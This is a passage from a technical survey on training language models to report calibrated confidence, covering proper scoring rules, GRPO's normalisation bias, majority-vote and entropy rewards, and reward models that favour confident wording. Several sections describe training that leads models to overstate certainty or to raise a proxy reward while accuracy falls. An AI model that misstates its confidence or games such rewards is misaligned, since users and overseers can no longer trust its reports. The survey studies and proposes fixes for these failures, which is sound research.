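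| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correctness reward, with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
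| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement in its Brier score came from lowering the model's overall confidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better. RLCR also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Its discrimination was 0.69, while the correctness-trained model scored 0.50, which is no better than chance.

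On the other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of the correctness-trained model, but at 21 percentage points it was still large. Lucky results can also go unnoticed in an average. The correctness-trained model stated 85–100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it got about 90% right.

The written analysis accounts for only part of the improvement, and the reward mattered much more than the prompt. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the output was less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

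In another experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The separate classifier did equally well on calibration and better on discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up after a warm-up on 500 analyses written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy back to 49.8%.

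The benefit varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

The team also checked whether the confidences were consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. An evaluator can check this without an answer key. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

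### RLCR as an average over thresholds

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to the threshold grade at t = 0.5. The model trained with it had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA. This reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%.

RLCR in effect applies every threshold at once. Suppose a model states confidence c, and the designer treats it as answering at every threshold t below c and abstaining at every threshold above. Multiplying the threshold grade by (1 − t) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Twice the uniform average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then

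2 ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and

−2 ∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c² for a wrong one.

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. The identity also explains why the reward never favours a deliberately wrong answer. At each threshold, such an answer earns at most 0, the grade for abstaining, and choosing an answer more likely to be correct never lowers the best expected grade. Averaging over thresholds preserves both properties.

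Without the factor (1 − t), the average is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* studies this reward under the name "Brier-log Hybrid", because it resembles the log score at high confidence and a scaled Brier score at low confidence. An honest report earns p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right is still the best one to give. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. A designer can therefore punish confident errors almost as severely as the log score does, without encouraging deliberate mistakes.

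### Training only the confidence

Another way to keep the confidence reward from distorting the answers is to fix each answer before scoring the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then trained only the step in which it stated a confidence from 0 to 10, using the log score as the reward. The model could not increase its reward by changing its answer, so the reward did not need a separate term for correctness.

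They trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The improvement carried over only partly to multiple-choice tests. On medical questions, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, it barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, although discrimination improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

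A linear probe was slightly better calibrated than the trained model on TriviaQA but much worse on the other two tests. Damani and colleagues likewise found that their probe lost most of its advantage outside the training domain. In both studies, the confidence the model learned to express transferred better than the probe's estimates.

The log score can be infinite, so designers have to limit it, but some ways of doing this reward overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a way of training models to forecast events, shows that the score stops being proper if the designer treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when the unlikely outcome happens. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure then expects a higher score from claiming certainty (−0.0069) than from reporting honestly (−0.0079). Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead limited the confidence at both ends, so a report of 100% counts as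 slightly less. Claiming certainty then earns no more than stating the highest confidence allowed, and honest reports remain optimal.

#### Scoring every possible confidence at once

Reinforcement learning draws one confidence at a time and scores it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by using the probability that the model assigns to each confidence it could state, from 0% to 100%. If the model would state i% with probability qᵢ, the loss is

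Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

They call this the tokenized Brier score. It is the average Brier score the model would get by sampling its confidence many times, but the software calculates it in one step. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "70%". Like the ordinary Brier score, the loss penalizes random noise in the stated confidence.

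ConfTuner needs no reinforcement learning, and its training took four minutes on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five datasets. With the same loss, Qwen2.5-7B's error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. A proper score rewards accurate confidence most, but it does not guarantee that the model will learn to report it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data quality, model design and the training process also affect calibration.

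The skill carried over to other ways of expressing doubt. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model only on percentages, then asked it to express its uncertainty in words. The model produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". When another model converted these phrases into percentages, the average calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the original Llama model.

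### Using the probabilities of the options

When a model chooses from a fixed list, a designer can use the probability it assigns to the chosen option as its confidence. The model doesn't have to generate anything extra, but this method works poorly when the model writes out its reasoning before choosing. In an Amazon study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models. The models assigned the chosen option a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the answers, depending on the model and task.

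To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option at least 92% of the time, again with near certainty. The final probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is little guide to whether the reasoning is right. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't correct this by favouring better-calibrated attempts, because the model produces hardly any.

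Their solution trains the reasoning on correctness and adjusts the option probabilities separately. The adjustment pushes the probability of the model's choice towards 1 if the choice was correct, and makes the probabilities of all the options more equal if it was wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-1.7B from 24 percentage points to 16, with accuracy unchanged at about 74%. Training the same model directly on the right options, without reasoning, gave a calibration error of 7 points but an accuracy of 69%.

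The adjustment is not a proper score. With K options and a choice that has a chance p of being right, the average target for the chosen option is

p + (1 − p)/K.

If a model choosing between two options has a 70% chance of being right, the target for its confidence is 85%, so even perfect training would leave it overconfident. On a two-option content moderation task, where the models were right about 89% of the time, the formula predicts overconfidence of five or six points. The measured calibration errors were seven to nine points. Yaldiz and colleagues found that correcting the probabilities after training generally gave the best calibration, which is consistent with this flaw.

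#### Correctness minus the model's own probability

A different reward does lead to honest option probabilities. The model draws option a with probability pₐ and receives

cₐ − pₐ,

where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. *SanSi* (2026), which trained a model to choose among listed options, explains the effect of subtracting the probability. The more confident the model was in an option, the less it earns if that option is right and the more it loses if it is wrong.

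Suppose "yes" is right 70% of the time on questions like this one, but the model gives it a probability of 90%. When the model draws "yes", its average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so training makes "yes" less likely. When it draws "no", the average is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes "no" more likely. Once the model's probability for "yes" reaches 70%, both averages are zero and training no longer favors either answer.

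Antunes and colleagues give a short proof for any number of options. The basic policy-gradient method multiplies each reward by the gradient of ln pₐ, which is the direction of change that makes the drawn option more likely. Averaged over the draws, the update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The last sum is Brier's original score over all the options, so the expected update follows half the score's negative gradient.

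The proof requires the software to treat the reward as a fixed number when it calculates the update. If the software also accounted for how changing pₐ would change the reward, it would maximize the average reward itself, and a belief of 70% would lead to a report of 60%.

When the right option is known for every training question, Antunes and colleagues prefer to minimize the Brier score directly, because drawing options at random only adds noise. The reward is useful when the designer learns only whether the chosen option was right. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong department may not find out which one was right. *SanSi* compared the reward with supervised training in three pairs of runs. Calibration error was lower with the reward in every pair (0.064–0.093 against 0.079–0.100), and accuracy was similar.

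This reward suits models that choose an answer without written reasoning. After reasoning, pₐ is nearly always close to 1, so the reward is about 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is the ordinary correctness reward minus 1, so it does not improve calibration.

### Several answers with a confidence for each

A single answer leaves out the alternatives that a doctor or researcher might want to check. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists of answers. The model gives K different answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is

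number of right answers − average Brier penalty over the K confidences.

In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model suggests tuberculosis with 40% confidence, and pneumonia and bronchitis with 30% each. The model also receives a reward for correct formatting, which requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100% when only one answer can be right.

The team trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with single-answer RLCR models, which they sampled three times.

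| Task | Method | Right answers per set | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer, sampled three times | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| | Three answers at once | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | One answer, sampled three times | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| | Three answers at once | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | One answer, sampled three times | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
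| | Three answers at once | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

For the list method, single-answer accuracy means the accuracy of the first answer in the list. Lists contained more right answers on all three tasks and used less than half as much text, partly because the model reasoned only once. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for whole sets of answers, meaning the stated confidences better matched how often a set contained a right answer.

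The drop in single-answer accuracy on medical diagnosis, from 55% to 43%, is a drawback. The reward counts right answers anywhere in the list, so it does not specifically encourage the model to put the best one first. A model trained to give a single answer may be better for someone who will read only one.

### What trained confidence measures

All these methods reduce calibration error on questions like those in training, but most work less well on other kinds of questions. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) suggests why. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The models answered without written reasoning.

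The study separates two quantities that confidence might track. Accuracy is the probability the model assigns to the right option. Consistency measures how much the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training questions had not covered. But on medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B stated high confidence when it reliably chose the same wrong option, as well as when it reliably chose the right one. Its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81).

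On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered different specialties. When the team gave the arithmetic-trained models science and medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency instead. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

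Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned early in training to detect how settled their own answers were, and later learned how well they did on particular kinds of question. The first skill works on any subject, while the second helps only with similar questions. The models were small and the questions purely factual, so models that reason at length may behave differently. However, a badly chosen training target can't explain the result, because the target was the models' true accuracy.

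Proper scoring rules may not help a model flag its confident errors. If a model learned something false as firmly as it learned true things, its internal state may be the same in both cases. Suppose it answers each of 100 questions the same way every time, and 80 of those answers are right. If it cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, it scores best under any proper scoring rule by stating 80% confidence on all 100. It will then be perfectly calibrated without having flagged any errors. Letting it abstain would not help either, since any confidence threshold would make it answer all 100 questions or none.

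Suppose a model has learned to say 80% whenever its answer is settled, but on a new subject perhaps only 60 of 100 such answers are right. The model will be overconfident by 20 points, and its answers alone won't reveal this. A designer can correct its general level of confidence with a sample of questions from the new subject whose answers are known. Finding the individual errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document, a test of the code it wrote or a judgment from a model with different training. Li and colleagues tried this last approach by training their Llama model to judge answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024. The Llama model's confidence in those answers had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

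## Training methods that produce overconfidence

Under a proper scoring rule, a model earns the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence. But a training algorithm can only estimate that average, by repeatedly sampling a few outputs and converting their rewards into an update. One widely used algorithm gives some outcomes too much weight in this conversion, so a model can learn overconfidence even from a reward that favours honest reports.

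### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each question, the software takes five steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the model, typically between 4 and 32.
2. Calculate a reward for each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.
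5. Make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

Step 4 gives the answer's advantage. Subtracting the mean compares each answer with the model's other attempts at the same question. Dividing makes advantages similar in size across questions, whether the rewards in a group differed a lot or a little.

On a question with a fixed right answer, the division does not change which answers gain. If two of eight attempts are right, it raises their advantages from 0.75 to 1.73 and lowers those of the wrong attempts from −0.25 to −0.58. Forecasts of uncertain events differ because the number in step 4 depends on what happened.

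Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and a model reports 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| | If it rains (70%) | If it stays dry (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for reporting 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score for reporting 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted and divided | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

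If training subtracts only the mean score, the overconfident report of 0.9 has a negative average advantage and becomes rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes a small gain on a wet day count as much as a large loss on a dry one. The report of 0.9 scores above the mean seven times in ten, so training then makes it more common.

### Experiments with known and real probabilities

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this with the log score as the reward. The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own probability of a "yes". A minimal model learned to pick a probability from 1% to 99% for each category.

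In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted the results of real laboratory work. The model was given a gene that researchers had suppressed and a pattern of gene activity in the cell, and it stated the chance that suppressing the gene had a strong effect on the pattern. The suppressed genes used in the tests were not in the training data.

The team compared GRPO with a version that skips the division and with two other algorithms. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO trains a second model to predict the reward.

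| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Discrimination, synthetic | Discrimination, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 75% | 67% |

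In the synthetic experiment, the model trained with standard GRPO reported 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. This did not reduce accuracy, which depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below 50%.

The gene result may overstate how much overconfidence a careful developer would see. GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested a late version of the model to find out where it would settle. A developer who stopped training when the validation reward peaked would presumably have got a less overconfident model.

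### The feedback loop

The bias grows during training. When a model's reported probabilities range evenly from 1% to 99%, their scores vary about equally whether or not the event happens, so dividing by that variation does little harm. Training then moves the reports towards the more likely outcome. Among reports of 70%, 80% and 90%, the scores differ only slightly if the event happens and much more if it does not. GRPO therefore divides by a larger number when the event does not happen, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The reports then rise, which increases the imbalance and weakens the penalty further.

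*AlphaBet* extends this analysis to any number of outcomes. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that its current reports would receive if k happened. With large groups, the division trains the model as if the probability of k were proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε).

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 if it happens and 0.3 if it does not. Ignoring ε, the two weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1. The effective target is therefore 7/8, or about 0.88, so the update favours reporting 88% over the honest 70%.

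For yes-or-no events, the formula also shows where the loop ends. If the reports cluster closely around an average r, the ratio of the two standard deviations, σ(no)/σ(yes), is about r/(1 − r) under any smooth, strictly proper score. The effective target then has odds of

q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r).

| Average report when q = 0.7 | Effective target |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 |
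| 0.95 | 0.98 |

The target stays higher than the reported probabilities until they reach 100%. The same happens for any q above one half, while for any q below it the reports fall toward 0%. This matches the 99% and 1% reports in the synthetic experiment. Changing from the log score to the Brier score would not prevent this.

The distortion does not always sharpen forecasts. If the standard deviations were 0.2 when the event happens and 0.1 when it does not, the 70% event would have an effective target of 54%. With two outcomes, this occurs while the model still favors the less likely one, giving the 70% event an average probability of about one third. With more outcomes, *AlphaBet* notes that dividing by the standard deviation can also shift probability from one outcome to another. It proves that the target becomes sharper when likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

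### Tests on real events

*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward, and another used the log score. The runs in each pair differed only in the division. The table gives results on 230 later events. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score is summed over all options.

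| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.01 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.52 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.13 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.54 | 13 |

Both models trained with the division finished with worse Brier scores than the untrained model's 0.731. Invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score, explain roughly half of the Brier gap in the first pair but none of it in the second. Among forecasts valid for both models in a pair, removing the division still gave significantly better scores, while accuracy did not differ significantly. In Murphy's decomposition, the damage came mainly from calibration error rather than a loss of resolution. The significance tests cover variation between events, not between training runs, so they don't measure how much a repeat run would differ.

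Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation fixes this. It preserves the direction of the average update and shrinks it only slightly, multiplying its size by 1 − 1/G for a group of G reports. Damani and colleagues also left out the division in RLCR.

### Rewarding agreement and certainty

Removing the division does not help when the reward itself favours certainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole answers only for being correct inherently produces overconfidence, even with a perfect answer key. Some developers without an answer key go further and reward the model for agreeing with itself.

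*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into two families, one of which uses agreement among samples. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead groups answers by meaning and trains the model to reduce the entropy across the groups. Its rationale is that a robust model should make confident and consistent predictions on unlabeled questions.

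The other family of methods uses the model's certainty about each next token, usually by rewarding low entropy, as in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this method in language model post-training.

#### Why accuracy can rise at first

Agreement rewards train a model to give its most common answer every time. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer in 60% of runs, and on the other 30 it does so in 40%.

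| | Before training | After complete agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 54% | 70% |
| Average share of the most common answer | 60% | 100% |
| How often the most common answer is right | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points although the model has learned no new facts. If we take the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, the model goes from slightly underconfident before training to 30 points overconfident afterwards.

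He and colleagues prove that majority-vote training converges on the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more common. A round of training run to completion would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, though real updates move only part of the way. With a factor of 2.72, a 60% share would grow to 80%, then 92%, then 97% over three completed rounds.

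They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

Even a wrong majority can give partly useful rewards, which *ETTRL* (2025) calls a "lucky hit". If 30% of samples give the same wrong answer, 10% are right and the other 60% are scattered among different wrong answers, the reward correctly rejects that 60%. It still rewards the common error and rejects the right answer.

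Taking more samples does not correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 samples and more than 99% with 256.

#### Results in favour of these methods

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that majority-vote training improved accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models. The paper's own method, which can sometimes recover a correct minority answer, gained 21.7 points.

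When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer at first matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards failed more visibly. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

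Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one test, the model's initial majority answer was wrong on nearly all of 32 problems, but the model improved on other benchmarks. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise found that the risk of collapse grows with the number of training problems and the model's initial entropy. Models that began confident never collapsed, though avoiding collapse does not make a model's confidence accurate.

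#### Effects on diversity

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B without labels on the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics competition. They compared pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent.

| Training | AIME24 (the training problems) | AIME25 | MATH-500 |
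|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
| Majority vote | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| Majority vote with novelty (EVOL-RL) | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 79.6 / 93.6 |

After majority-vote training, the two AIME24 figures were identical. The model solved five of the 30 problems on essentially every attempt and never solved the other 25, so repeated sampling no longer revealed any doubt. This would look like an improvement on a test that measured only consistency.

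EVOL-RL, the team's alternative, still gives every majority answer a higher reward than any minority answer. Within each group, it gives more to answers whose reasoning differs from the rest, and it adds a bonus for entropy. This preserved many correct alternatives and usually also improved single-attempt accuracy. Pass@16 does not measure calibration, though, because a model can keep many alternatives available without giving each one the right probability.

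#### Effects on stated confidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, trained models without labels to answer questions and state their confidence, then measured calibration directly. Training used a majority-vote reward for the answer and a Brier penalty for the confidence. In one version, the confidence target was 1 if the answer matched the majority and 0 if it did not. In TTCL, the target was the share of samples that gave the same answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME24 and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

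| Confidence target | AIME24 accuracy | Calibration error | Natural Questions accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.4% | 0.74 | 8.6% | 0.86 |
| Match with the majority (1 or 0) | 26.7% | 0.60 | 10.9% | 0.84 |
| Share of matching samples | 28.3% | 0.07 | 10.6% | 0.16 |

On Natural Questions, the two trained versions have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration. Training the model to treat the majority answer as certainly correct left it about as overconfident as before. The share of matching samples is a better target because it is lower when the samples disagree.

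The share of sampled answers that agree is a useful confidence target only while it still reflects the model's doubt. The answer reward makes samples agree more often, which raises this share and the model's stated confidence with it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model can then settle on one wrong answer with confidence near 1. To prevent this, they record the distribution of answers before training and take the targets from that record. After each pass through the questions, they move the record only 1% of the way towards the new distribution.

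This preserves the model's initial uncertainty but cannot correct it. If the original model gave the same wrong answer every time, its target would be 100%. True labels also gave better calibration across four mathematics tests, where Qwen3-4B had an average calibration error of 0.11 with TTCL and 0.03 when trained with the answers to the same test questions.

He et al. see more promise in rewards that don't depend on the model's opinion, such as those based on running a program or checking a proof. These checks can reject an answer even when all the model's samples agree on it.

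### Checks to run during training

A developer can test an algorithm on a very simple model before using it on a large one. As in the synthetic experiment, she can create events with known probabilities, train the simple model on them and check whether the probabilities it reports converge to the known ones. This test would expose the fault in GRPO with very little compute.

During the main run, she should test each saved checkpoint on separate questions with known answers and record several measures together:

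- **Proper scores.** The Brier and log scores should both improve, including whichever one is not the reward. In the *AlphaBet* runs with the division, both became steadily worse while accuracy stayed much the same.
- **Calibration and discrimination.** A reliability diagram shows whether reports are drifting towards 0% and 100%.
- **Score spread by outcome.** If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the developer should compare that number between events that happened and events that did not, among forecasts of similar probability. A large difference means that the effective target has moved.
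- **Invalid outputs.** She should report scores both with and without them, since they can account for much of a difference between two models.
- **Agreement and coverage.** If samples agree more often while pass@16 falls, the model is losing alternatives that might have been right.
- **Reward against true accuracy.** In training without labels, a small labelled sample shows when the two begin to diverge. Answer length and repetition can give further warning.

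Developers should use the proper scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. If those scores get worse while accuracy holds steady, the model is assigning worse probabilities to its answers, and more training of the same kind is likely to add to the problem.

Calibration error alone is a poor guide to how training affects a model's confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on their own answers. It found that if a model starts out overconfident, any method that lowers its confidence appears to help, even one that leaves it badly underconfident. The paper recommends calibrating the model before training and measuring changes from that baseline.

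It also recommends separately checking discrimination, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One training method, focal loss, produced a calibration error of 0.147, but adjusting the temperature without labels reduced this to 0.094, close to the 0.090 of standard training. After the adjustment, its discrimination was 0.750, against 0.699 for standard training. A developer who looked only at the initial calibration error would have rejected the method with better discrimination.

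## Human raters and reward models that prefer confident answers

Reward models, which grade answers that no program can check, learn from people's preferences. If people choose confident wording more often than the answers' accuracy justifies, the reward model learns to favor it too, and the model trained with it learns to sound overconfident.

### How the preference enters and grows

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a rater chose. Training raises the reward for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In the usual method, the predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the two rewards.

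Suppose raters compare answers that are identical except that one begins with "I think", and they choose the plain one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the plain answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The main model then trains on that reward, usually with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of plain wording by e^(0.20/β). The table assumes the model initially hedges half of its answers.

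| Strength of the drift penalty, β | Share of answers still hedged |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore almost eliminate expressions of doubt.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this preference in four public datasets of human and synthetic comparisons. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). So the raters favoured plain statements over expressions of either doubt or certainty.

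An open reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", so the scores could not depend on correctness. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The test may exaggerate the gap, because the training data contained full answers rather than fragments like these. But GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models changed in the same direction. They expressed uncertainty more often than certainty before training on human feedback, and certainty more often than uncertainty afterwards.

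Tone also affects which errors raters report. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously or assertively, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with the researchers' own checks. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because better answers sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told the model to act as if it didn't know the topic, so it probably changed more than the tone.

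### Rewards for high stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence when nothing else changes. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one stating 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, for both chosen and rejected answers. When they gave the rejected answer high confidence and the chosen answer low confidence, the reward models picked the rejected answer far more often than before.

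The team proposed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, makes two copies of each answer in a pair, one stating high confidence and one stating low confidence. It then retrains the reward model to prefer the high-confidence copy of the chosen answer and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before grading the answer, then adjusts the reward to

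r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5),

where r is the answer's reward, a is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows Llama3-8B's average results over six datasets when it answered without written reasoning. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
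| Ordinary reward model | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| Ordinary reward model, with prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

The bias shows in the third row, where the model's accuracy and calibration error add up to between 0.99 and 1.00 on every dataset, as happens when a model's stated confidence is close to 100% on every answer. Ordinary training without confidence prompts did not raise the average calibration error, though it raised the error on some datasets.

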